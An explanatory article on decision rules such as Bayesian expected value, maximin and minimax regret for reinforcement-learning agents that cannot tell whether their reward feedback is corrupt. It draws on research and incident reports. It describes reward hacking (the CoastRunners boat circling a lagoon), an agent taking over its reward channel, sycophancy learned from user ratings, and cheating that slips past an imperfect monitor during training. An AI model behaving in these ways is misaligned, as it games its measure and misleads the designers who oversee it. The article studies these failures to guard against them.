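# Minimax regret or Bayes for agents unsure whether their feedback is corrupt

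## The problem and the four decision rules

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A person may give the reward by hand, or a second program may compute it from a camera image or a game score. Either way, the designers rely on the reward to track what they want. When it doesn't, the agent has to decide how to act when its evidence about what each action is worth may be wrong. Statisticians and economists knew this problem long before anyone trained a machine this way, and they have proposed several rules that lead to different actions.

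A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on those points, expecting a high score to go with a good race. The agent found a secluded lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

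*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) groups the boat with failures that have very different causes. In one, a house robot steps into the shower, the water short-circuits its reward sensor, and the sensor shows the maximum reward for as long as the robot stands there. In another, a more capable agent takes over its reward channel and sets the reward itself. In a third, an agent learns what people want by watching a supervisor, misreads the supervisor's actions in one situation, and rates that situation far too highly.

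In all of these cases, the observed reward differs from the true reward. The true reward of an outcome is what it is worth by the designers' intent, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. Feedback is corrupt when the two differ systematically, whatever the cause, so a software bug, a wet sensor, an honest misjudgement and deliberate tampering all count. In the lagoon, the observed reward was high, but Everitt and colleagues put the true reward at zero.

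Ratings from people can be corrupt in this sense without anyone lying. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on a new reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that users leave on replies. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in OpenAI's early assessment, it was one of several changes that together may have made the model flatter users. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's description of the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and its explanation that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The users' approval was real, but it measured something other than what the designers wanted.

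Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that the documents accompanying recent frontier models still record reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without solving it in the intended way. Lowering the reward when an automated monitor detects cheating can help at first, but the monitor makes errors, and training can then strengthen the cheating it misses. However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

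### The corrupt reward decision process

To reason about such cases precisely, Everitt and colleagues extended the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. A Markov decision process has a finite list of states the agent can be in, such as at the sink or in the shower, and a list of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A reward function assigns each state a number, here between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward over time.

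A corrupt reward Markov decision process has one more part, a corruption function. Write Ṙ(s) for the true reward of state s and R̂(s) for the observed reward. The corruption function C takes a state and its true reward and returns the number that the agent receives:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

For the house robot, C returns 1 in the shower regardless of the true reward and returns the true reward in every sound state. For the boat, C raises the reward on the loop in the lagoon and leaves it unchanged on most of the course.

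A policy can draw only on the agent's past states, past actions and observed rewards, not on the true rewards. Suppose the robot has observed a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. This record fits a process where the shower's true reward is 1 and nothing is corrupt, but it also fits one where the shower's true reward is 0 and there is a short circuit. A policy behaves identically in both because both produce the same record, yet a robot that stays in the shower does perfectly in the first and collects no true reward in the second. Everitt and colleagues model this uncertainty by assuming the agent knows a class of processes that includes its own, but not which one it is in. They also proved that if the class allows every kind of corruption, no policy does well in all of its processes.

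They measure a policy's performance by its regret. A policy's regret in a given process is the true reward that the best policy for that process would collect, minus the true reward that this policy collects. If the shower is really worth 1, a robot that spends 100 steps there has no regret. If the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 0.6, the same 100 steps give a regret of about 60. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret over all processes in the class.

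An ordinary reinforcement learner avoids these complications by maximising observed reward, so it heads for the shower. An agent that doubts its feedback instead tries to maximise true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it. The decision rules for such an agent differ in what it should do when the evidence doesn't settle what the true reward is.

### Why bias is harder than noise

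Most reinforcement learning methods already tolerate random error in the reward. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, write feedback in a form that shows why systematic error is another matter. Each rating is a sum of three terms:

observed reward = true reward + bias + noise

The noise averages zero, while the bias is a fixed amount that depends on the situation and the action. For example, an action might have a true reward of 0.3, a bias of 0.5, and independent noise that typically moves a rating up or down by 0.2. After 100 ratings the noise contributes an error of about 0.02 to the average, and after 10,000 ratings about 0.002. The average settles on 0.8, so further ratings make the agent more certain of a wrong number.

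Bias does harm when it favours some actions over others, because an agent that searches for high observed reward will tend to find those actions, as the boat found its lagoon. A bias that added the same amount to every action would still leave the best action ranked first. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that true and observed reward never differ by more than a modest amount, but pointed out that all their own examples break this assumption, because a corrupt state may show a high reward and be worth little or nothing.

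An agent can sometimes detect the bias by asking more people, but Ghasemi and Crowley describe a case in which it can't. For example, ten raters might compare two answers to a contested question, with seven consistently giving the first answer a high score and three consistently preferring the second. In one possible world, the seven are honest and the first answer is better. In another, the seven are flattering the person who asked, the three are honest, and the second answer is better. The ratings are the same in both worlds, so the agent can't tell the worlds apart using an average, a median or any other calculation from them. If it relies on ratings alone, it will lose reward in one world or the other, in proportion to the number of decisions it makes. To distinguish the worlds, it needs information from outside the ratings. Ghasemi and Crowley use occasional audits, which check an action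 against the truth.

Econometricians call this kind of obstacle an identification problem. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. His basic example is missing data. If a hospital loses the records of a fifth of its patients and nobody knows why, the survival rate among all patients can be narrowed only to a range 20 percentage points wide. Doubling the number of patients also doubles the number of missing records, so the range stays just as wide. Manski writes that only better data can solve such problems. An agent whose feedback may be corrupt has the same problem, except that it may not know which of its records are bad.

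Until the better data arrive, the agent still has to do something.

### One choice, two possible truths

A small table can show how the rules disagree. An agent's feedback strongly favours one course of action, but the agent can't tell whether the feedback is corrupt. It must choose one of three actions and can't randomize among them. The numbers in the table are true rewards, in arbitrary units.

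| Action | Value if the feedback is honest | Value if the feedback is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the feedback | 10 | 0 |
| Hedge | 7 | 3 |
| Fall back on a known default | 4 | 4 |

The boat example illustrates the rows. Following the feedback means circling in the lagoon, which is excellent if the designers care about points and worthless if they care about the race. Hedging means racing the course with detours to hit targets. The default is a previously tested autopilot route, so its value doesn't depend on whether the score is a good guide.

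Decision theorists call the columns states of nature. A state of nature is one full account of how things might be, including the corruption function, so it covers more than a state of the decision process, which is just somewhere the agent can be. In the formulas that follow, s is a state of nature and v(a, s) is the value of action a if s is the truth.

Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an action if another is at least as good in both columns and better in one. This test comes before any of the rules, but it eliminates nothing from the table, because following the feedback is best in the honest column and worst in the corrupt one, the default has the opposite pattern, and hedging sits between them in both. Manski concludes that in cases like this, nobody can call one of the surviving actions optimal without knowing the true state, and the most one can get from a rule is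 a choice with a reasonable justification. Each rule reflects a different idea of what counts as reasonable.

### Bayesian expected value

The Bayesian rule needs a prior, a probability distribution over the states of nature that the agent holds before it sees the data. Here the prior comes down to one number, the chance p that the feedback is corrupt. The rule weights each value by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. With π(s) for the probability of state s:

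choose a to maximise Σₛ π(s) v(a, s)

Following the feedback is worth 10(1 − p), hedging is worth 7(1 − p) + 3p = 7 − 4p, and the default is worth 4 for any p. At p = 0.1 these values are 9, 6.6 and 4, so the agent follows the feedback. Following and hedging are both worth 5 at p = 0.5, and above that the agent hedges. Hedging and the default are both worth 4 at p = 0.75, and above that the agent takes the default.

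In this table, a rough prior is enough to choose an action. Someone who estimates the risk of corruption at 0.1 and someone who estimates it at 0.4 choose the same action. They would choose differently only if their estimates fell on different sides of 0.5 or 0.75. Some agents, however, cannot make even that rough estimate. If nothing in the record distinguishes a short-circuited sensor from a sound one, it is hard to see what would justify 0.4 over 0.6, and the choice between following and hedging depends on which estimate the agent uses.

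Once the agent has data, it updates the prior using Bayes' rule and applies the same formula to the posterior. The table is easiest to read as a choice at a single moment, where p already reflects what the agent has learned.

### Maximin

An agent without a prior can look at how badly each action might turn out. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, picks the action whose worst possible value is highest:

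choose a to maximise minₛ v(a, s)

The worst values are 0 for following the feedback, 3 for hedging and 4 for the default. Maximin chooses the default because its worst value is the highest. It ignores probabilities, so it would make the same choice even if the agent had excellent grounds to put the chance of corruption at one in a million. Maximin, which isn't one of the four rules in dispute, is the cautious extreme that they either avoid or approach.

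"Minimax loss" and "maximin value" are two names for the same rule, which is different from minimax regret. Statisticians often count losses where economists count gains, and making the largest loss as small as possible is the same as making the smallest gain as large as possible.

### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed in the early 1950s to apply the worst-case idea to regret. For a single choice, regret is the shortfall between what an action yields in a state and what the best available action would have yielded there. This is the measure Everitt and colleagues use for policies, on a smaller scale. The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

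choose a to minimise maxₛ ( max_b v(b, s) − v(a, s) )

where b runs over all the available actions. If the feedback is honest, the best available value is 10, and if it is corrupt, the best available value is 4. Subtracting each entry in the payoff table from the best value in its column gives the regrets.

| Action | Regret if honest | Regret if corrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the feedback | 0 | 4 | 4 |
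| Hedge | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fall back on a known default | 6 | 0 | 6 |

An agent using minimax regret hedges. The default, which is the best option under maximin, ranks last under minimax regret, because an agent that takes it gives up 6 units if the feedback was not corrupt.

Manski remarks that people sometimes mistake this rule for maximin, since neither uses probabilities and both look at a worst case. He compares them using a planner who must give everybody one of two treatments and knows only a range for the average result of each. Suppose treatment A saves between 40 and 50 percent of patients and treatment B between 30 and 90 percent. Under maximin, the planner compares the low ends and picks A. Under minimax regret, the planner compares how far each treatment could fall short of the other. A could fall short by as much as 50 percentage points, if it saves 40 percent and B would have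 saved 90. B could fall short by at most 20, if it saves 30 percent and A would have saved 50, so the planner picks B.

Unlike maximin, minimax regret ignores whatever the agent can't affect. Suppose the boat's owners hold an insurance policy that pays 10 units if the feedback is corrupt, no matter what the boat does. Every entry in the corrupt column rises by 10, including the best one, so the regrets don't change and minimax regret still recommends hedging. The Bayesian comparison doesn't change either, since all three expected values rise by 10p. But under maximin, the worst values become 10, 7 and 4, and the choice switches from the default to following the feedback. It seems odd that a payment nobody can influence should decide what the boat does, though a defender of maximin could reply that the payment has removed the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

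### Sets of priors and maxmin expected utility

An agent may know something about the probabilities but not enough to choose one exact prior. For example, an engineer may be confident that the chance of a faulty sensor is between 5% and 60%, but have no grounds for saying more. A set of priors, usually written Γ (Gamma), represents this state of knowledge. It contains every prior that the agent treats as admissible.

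*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) motivates the idea with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random pays $100. People are typically indifferent between black and red within each urn, but they prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one. No single prior fits these preferences. Preferring the known urn for both colours implies that black and red each have a chance below one half in the unknown urn, but the two chances must add up to one.

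Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person has too little information about the unknown urn to form one prior, considers a set of them, and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. (Utility is the economists' measure of what an outcome is worth to the person choosing.) If the chance of black could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and utility simply follows the money, either bet on the unknown urn rates at 30 dollars, against 50 for the known urn. In general the rule is:

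choose a to maximise min over π in Γ of Σₛ π(s) v(a, s)

No action in the payoff table does better under corrupt feedback than under honest feedback. Each action's expected value is therefore lowest under the prior that makes corruption most likely, so finding that minimum only requires calculating the expected value for that prior.

| Range for the chance of corruption | Follow the feedback | Hedge | Default | Choice |
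|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.3 | 7 | 5.8 | 4 | Follow the feedback |
| 0.05 to 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 | Hedge |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Default |

With the engineer's range of 0.05 to 0.6, the agent hedges. If the range stops at 0.3, the agent follows the feedback, as the Bayesian with a prior of 0.1 does. If it covers every probability from 0 to 1, the agent judges each action by its worst payoff in the table and makes the same choice as maximin. How cautiously the agent acts therefore depends on how wide a range somebody chooses. In this table no action does better under corruption than under honesty, so the bottom of the range has no effect and a maxmin agent acts like a Bayesian whose prior is the top of the range. If an action did better under corruption, its least favourable prior would be at the bottom.

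### Gamma-minimax

Statisticians had reached much the same idea earlier. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces it to a proposal by Robbins in 1951 and places it between the Bayesian approach, which looks for procedures that work well on average, and minimax, which guards against the least favourable outcome however improbable. Gamma-minimax picks the decision procedure δ, a plan for turning data into an action, whose expected loss is smallest under the worst prior in the set:

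choose δ to minimise max over π in Γ of the expected loss of δ under π

When there is nothing further to observe, a procedure is an action. If loss is the negative of value, the largest expected loss over the engineer's range is −4 for following the feedback, −4.6 for hedging and −4 for the default. Hedging has the smallest of these, so it is the Gamma-minimax choice. The calculation is the same as for maxmin expected utility.

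Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use this formula to put the other rules on one scale. A set with a single prior gives the Bayesian rule, and a set containing every prior gives maximin. They also give a version that measures regret instead of loss. The two versions can rank actions differently when the set has more than one prior. With a single prior they always agree, because the best achievable loss, averaged over states, is then the same constant for every action. At p = 0.1 the expected regrets are 0.4 for following the feedback, 2.8 for hedging and 5.4 for the default, the same ranking as before.

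With several priors, that constant changes from one prior to the next, so the loss and regret versions can lead to different choices, as they do in the engineer's case. For corruption probabilities from 0.05 to 0.6, following the feedback has a largest expected regret of 2.4, reached at 0.6. The largest expected regrets for hedging and the default are 2.9 and 5.7, both reached at 0.05, where the feedback is probably honest and caution gives up the most. The agent therefore follows the feedback under the regret version but hedges under the loss version, even though the table and the set of priors are the same. If the set is widened to include every prior, the largest regrets return to 4, 3 and 6, and the agent hedges under the regret version too, as minimax regret requires.

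## The case for Bayesian expected value

Bayesian expected value requires the most information of the four rules, because the agent must assign a single probability to every state of nature. Its defenders reply that an agent whose choices are consistent already behaves as if it had such probabilities. Savage based his argument for this on preferences, and Wald based his on avoidable losses.

### Savage's axioms

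In 1954 Savage set out to derive probabilities from choices. His framework has states of nature, consequences, and acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state. For example, following the feedback is an act that yields 10 units if the feedback is honest and 0 if it is corrupt. Savage proposed axioms that an agent's preferences among acts should satisfy. One axiom requires that the agent can rank any two acts and that its rankings never form a cycle.

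Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, summarises Savage's proof that an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms exactly when some probability distribution and utility function make the agent always prefer the act with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine the probability distribution uniquely, and they determine the utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. So the agent doesn't have to start with a prior, and somebody who saw enough of its choices could work out its prior.

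The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them. More exactly, for any event A and any acts f, g, h and h′, if the agent prefers "f if A happens, otherwise h" to "g if A happens, otherwise h", it must also prefer "f if A happens, otherwise h′" to "g if A happens, otherwise h′".

For example, suppose the boat race might be called off, in which case the boat gets the same payoff whichever act it chose. Under the principle, the size of this payoff shouldn't affect the choice between following the feedback and taking the default. Expected value satisfies the principle, but maximin violates it, for much the same reason that the insurance payment changed its choice. Maximin ranks the default above following the feedback if the payoff for a cancelled race is 20 units, but ranks them equally if it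 is −5, because both acts then have a worst value of −5.

Savage's theorem implies that anyone who accepts his axioms ought to act as if they had a single prior, so anyone who refuses to have one must say which axiom they reject.

### Undominated rules and the priors behind them

Wald's argument assumes less about preferences. It applies the dominance test, which eliminated nothing from the payoff table, to whole decision procedures. A procedure's risk in a state is its expected loss in that state. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. Wald's complete class theorem says that, under certain conditions, every admissible procedure is a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of Bayes rules.

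*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives a geometric proof for a finite number of states, which the payoff table can illustrate. Each action is a point, with its value under honest feedback on the horizontal axis and its value under corrupt feedback on the vertical axis, so the three actions are (10, 0), (7, 3) and (4, 4). A prior fixes the slope of a set of parallel lines, each joining points of equal expected value. The Bayesian picks the action whose line has the highest expected value. All three actions are admissible, and each is a Bayes choice for some range of priors.

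The proof needs randomization, which the original table ruled out. Suppose hedging were worth only 6 if the feedback is honest and 1.5 if it is corrupt. Neither of the other two actions would dominate it, yet no prior would recommend it, because it would beat following the feedback only if the chance of corruption were above about 0.73 and beat the default only if that chance were below about 0.44. But an agent that tossed a fair coin between following and the default would average 7 if the feedback is honest and 2 if it is corrupt, which is better than hedging in both cases. Once such mixtures are available, the set of achievable points is convex, so each admissible point has a straight line that touches the set there without cutting through it.

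With infinitely many states, the theorem also requires, roughly, that the set of states be closed and bounded and that the loss not jump upwards in the limit. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that without compactness or continuity some admissible procedures are not Bayes, and restores the equivalence between admissibility and Bayes optimality by allowing infinitely small probabilities. A standard example is using the average of some noisy measurements to estimate a quantity that could lie anywhere on the number line. If the noise is normal and the loss is squared error, no procedure dominates the average, but it is not the Bayes rule for any ordinary prior. It is the limit of Bayes rules with increasingly wide priors. Wald had already dealt with such cases by extending the class of Bayes rules to include their limits, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures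 and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recounts.

Conversely, a Bayes rule is guaranteed to be admissible only if its prior gives some weight to every state (and, with infinitely many states, if risk varies continuously). For example, a reckless variant of following the feedback might also be worth 10 if the feedback is honest but do worse, at −5, if it is corrupt. The variant is dominated, but an agent that is sure the feedback is honest has no reason to avoid it.

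Wald's theorem shows that an agent can't escape priors by choosing a cleverer procedure, unless it is willing to accept a dominated one. It doesn't guarantee that the implied prior is sensible, or that the agent uses the same one throughout. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that a procedure can be admissible at every sample size while matching a different prior each time.

### Free evidence

A Bayesian agent also never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Suppose the agent puts the chance of corruption at 0.4, so its best action is to follow the feedback, with an expected value of 6. Before it acts, it can run a free test that raises an alarm in 80 percent of corrupt cases and 10 percent of honest ones.

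The alarm goes off with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. If it does, the chance of corruption rises to 0.32/0.38, or about 0.84, and the agent takes the default, which is worth 4. If there is no alarm, the chance of corruption falls to about 0.13, and the agent follows the feedback with an expected value of about 8.7. On average the agent gets 0.38 × 4 + 0.62 × 8.7, or about 6.9, compared with 6 without the alarm.

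The general proof is short. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the agent can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The best action given the evidence is therefore at least as good, by the agent's updated beliefs, as the action it had planned. Averaging over all the possible results gives the inequality that *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) states for any set of choices and any signal I:

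E[ maxₐ E(v(a) | I) ] ≥ maxₐ E(v(a))

The statistician I. J. Good published the result in 1967. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

The guarantee holds on average, under the agent's prior. In the example, there is a 6 percent chance that the feedback is uncorrupted but the alarm goes off anyway, in which case the agent gets 4 when it could have had 10. If the prior is badly wrong, the average may also be wrong.

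*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists what Good's theorem requires. The agent's prior must be proper, meaning its probabilities add up to one, and the agent must carry out the plans it makes. Its actions also mustn't change the probabilities of the states, so the theorem doesn't cover, for example, an agent whose choice could prompt somebody to tamper with the sensor. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that free evidence may not be worth having even for some agents that update by Bayes' rule. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs.

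Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, quantify how much an expert's results help an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. Before it starts, the agent sees the results the expert got from the best action, but not which action that was. An upper bound on the agent's expected regret is proportional to √(H − I), where H is its initial uncertainty about which action is best and I is how much of that uncertainty the expert's results remove on average. If they remove half, the bound falls by about 29 percent. This calculation assumes that the expert is reliable.

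### Doubt about the channel as one more unknown

A Bayesian agent treats corruption like any other unknown. It assigns corruption a probability and updates that probability after each observed reward, so it needs no special rule for corrupt feedback.

Take the house robot, and suppose that 2 percent of rooms corrupt its sensor. A sound room shows the maximum reward of 1 only once in a hundred cases, while a corrupting room shows it in nine cases out of ten. The robot enters the shower and observes a reward of 1. By Bayes' rule,

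P(corrupt | reward of 1) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

One surprisingly high reward has raised the chance of corruption from 2 percent to 65 percent. If corrupting rooms have an average true reward of 0.2, the shower's expected true reward is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.2, or about 0.48. Suppose the kitchen showed 0.6, a reading that sound rooms give far more often than corrupting ones. The robot has almost no reason to doubt that reading, so it prefers the kitchen to the shower.

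This depends on high rewards being rare in sound rooms. If one sound room in ten showed a reward of 1, the same calculation would put the chance of corruption at only about 0.16, and the robot would go back to the shower. So the agent needs to know what uncorrupted feedback looks like as well as how often feedback is corrupt.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how true reward changes as a system is pushed harder towards a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Under fairly general conditions, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. In the typical case of reward hacking, it rises at first and falls after that point. This theoretical result suggests that the highest scores deserve the most doubt, though it doesn't supply the numbers for Bayes' rule.

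The agent may also be unsure of the 2 percent figure, and it can put a prior on that rate. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown rate between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b), so a = 1 and b = 49 give the 0.02 in the example. If the agent audits n rooms and finds k of them corrupting, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n − k. The table shows how audits of other rooms would change the chance of corruption the robot infers from a reward of 1 in the shower, and which action it would take at that chance if it faced the choice in the payoff table.

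| Audits of other rooms | Average corruption rate | Chance the shower is corrupt after a reward of 1 | Action in the payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.65 | Hedge |
| 50 rooms, none corrupting | 0.01 | 0.48 | Follow the feedback |
| 10 rooms, 2 corrupting | 0.05 | 0.83 | Default |

The agent becomes more or less cautious as evidence about its sensor comes in, without anyone having to adjust a separate setting for caution.

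Using the observed frequency of faults instead of a prior can go badly wrong. An agent that checked ten rooms and found no faults would estimate the rate as zero, and then no reward, however strange, could make it suspect corruption. Polson and Zantedeschi use the same kind of estimate as their example of a dominated rule. They score forecasts by log loss, which is infinite when an event occurs that was given zero probability. For any true rate strictly between 0 and 1, the observed frequency does worse than a Bayesian forecast that adds half a fault to the count and one room to the total. After ten clean checks, that forecast is 0.5/11, or about 4.5 percent.

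Current work on language models uses similar methods. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a Beta distribution for the unknown probability that one answer is preferable to another. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) estimates the chance that a partial chain of reasoning will reach a correct answer by averaging over many reward hypotheses, weighted by posterior probability. Computing that average exactly is generally infeasible, and averaging protects an agent from corrupt labels only if some of the hypotheses allow for corruption.

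### Checking a reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the reward it observes there is too high, it never gets evidence to the contrary, and Everitt and colleagues found that even an agent maximising expected true reward can settle permanently on such a state. They also describe a richer kind of feedback, which they call decoupled, that removes this obstacle. An agent in state s receives a report about a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth.

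Their example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state may give false reports about any state, while an uncorrupted state's reports are always true.

| Kind of feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |
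| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the same full report from both states. That report could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because that would also require two corrupt states.

The remaining doubt is harmless here because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all three possibilities. It would matter if the agent also had an option known to be worth 0.5, which would be the best choice if the true rewards are (0, 0) but worse than state 2 if they are (0, 1).

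The general theorem allows any finite number of states, of which at most q are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can observe that reward from a state known to be sound or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. If q is 2 and the agent observes the shower's reward from five states, at most two observations are false, so at least three are true and agree with each other. With only four observations, the vote could be tied.

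The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy exists that learns all the true rewards in a finite expected number of steps, but their bound is about 21 billion steps for ten states, four actions and journeys of at most five steps on average. The proof relies on random wandering, so the bound is a poor guide to how fast a sensible agent would learn.

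A second theorem shows that, under the same conditions, the Bayesian agent's regret per step goes to zero as the time available grows. The proof compares the agent with a policy that explores until it has learned the true rewards and then uses a standard learning algorithm. That policy's regret per step goes to zero in every process the agent might face. If the Bayesian agent's regret per step did not go to zero in some process, its regret averaged over the prior would exceed the exploring policy's over a long enough time, because the prior gives that process a positive probability. This can't happen, because the Bayesian agent by definition has the lowest average regret under its prior.

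This is a strong result for the Bayesian side because it limits regret in each possible process, not just on average. It requires the prior to give some weight to every process in the class, and the class to include the true one.

The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. A wet sensor fits this assumption, but a supervisor with a mistaken opinion about showers doesn't, because they will give the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues say errors of this kind probably need different assumptions. They expect their conditions to hold for careful human evaluations given in the laboratory and for stories about human life, which an agent can hear in many places. Watching what a supervisor does is a borderline case. In one of their examples, an agent in a corrupt state misperceives a person's attempts to leave as attempts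 to stay. Its data fit accurate perception and corruption equally well, so if it thinks corruption is less likely, it stays there for good.

### The stated reward as evidence

The same reasoning applies when the designers write the reward function themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, and she writes a reward that sends it quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass where possible. The robot then meets lava, which she never thought about, and it may drive straight in if it takes the reward literally.

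Their model assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give a posterior over true rewards. The training environment contains no lava, so two candidate rewards that assign the same values to grass, dirt and targets but different values to lava give the same value to the robot's behaviour there. The stated reward therefore provides no evidence for one over the other. The robot's beliefs about lava remain the same as in its prior, even though the stated reward may include a definite number for lava.

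Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with lava on 5 percent of the test map and none on the training map. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. They also did better when two sensors that had agreed in training later disagreed, because they went to the target that both sensors recognised. The task was much harder for all the methods when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier that had never been trained on lava.

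The robots had Bayesian beliefs but did not choose actions by maximising expected value. Maximising expected value over the posterior is the same as using the average reward function, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that this throws away the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, it averages out as neutral and the robot drives through it. The researchers therefore sampled reward functions from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

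A Bayesian could answer that the prior is at fault. If crossing unfamiliar terrain carries a 10 percent chance of losing 50 units and otherwise loses nothing, the average loss is 5, and a robot maximising expected value will take any detour that loses less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case method steers the robot away from unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The method's choices can also change when somebody moves the zero point of the features, which has no effect on expected value.

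They thought the posterior would be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up that idea with an agent that chooses its own questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one posterior. It treats the designer's errors in different environments as independent, so if she has the same blind spot in all of them, the robot counts one mistake several times and becomes too confident. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true reward as unknown and the stated reward as an approximation to it.

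The original method shares this weakness because its model of the designer leaves out systematic bias. We also can't expect it to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward function close to the true one.

### Where the prior comes from

The Bayesian approach relies on a prior, and critics usually object that nobody has a credible one for the chance that feedback is corrupt. Bayesians reply that refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the judgement. In the payoff table, an engineer who chooses the default acts as if corrupt feedback were at least three times as likely as honest feedback. If the engineer would reject that estimate on seeing it written down, they have a reason to reconsider the choice. Colleagues can criticise a stated prior and audits can correct it, whereas a rule without a prior leaves the same trade-off between states unstated.

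The reply establishes less than it seems to, because the complete class theorem shows only that some set of weights would justify an engineer's choice, not that the engineer holds those weights as beliefs. In the theorem's geometric proof, the prior starts out as the slope of a line. Polson and Zantedeschi use separate notation for the slope and the prior, and the slope becomes a probability distribution only when they rescale it to sum to one. An engineer may choose the default because a regulator requires it, or because they dislike wide swings in outcome, without believing anything about the chance of corruption.

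Critics also question whether rationality requires Savage's axioms. Formenti illustrates the doubt with another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", choosing the bet with known chances both times. But the two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow, when both bets in the first pair lose and both in the second win. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers red to black must therefore also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Formenti thinks the common pattern is defensible, at least when the stakes are high.

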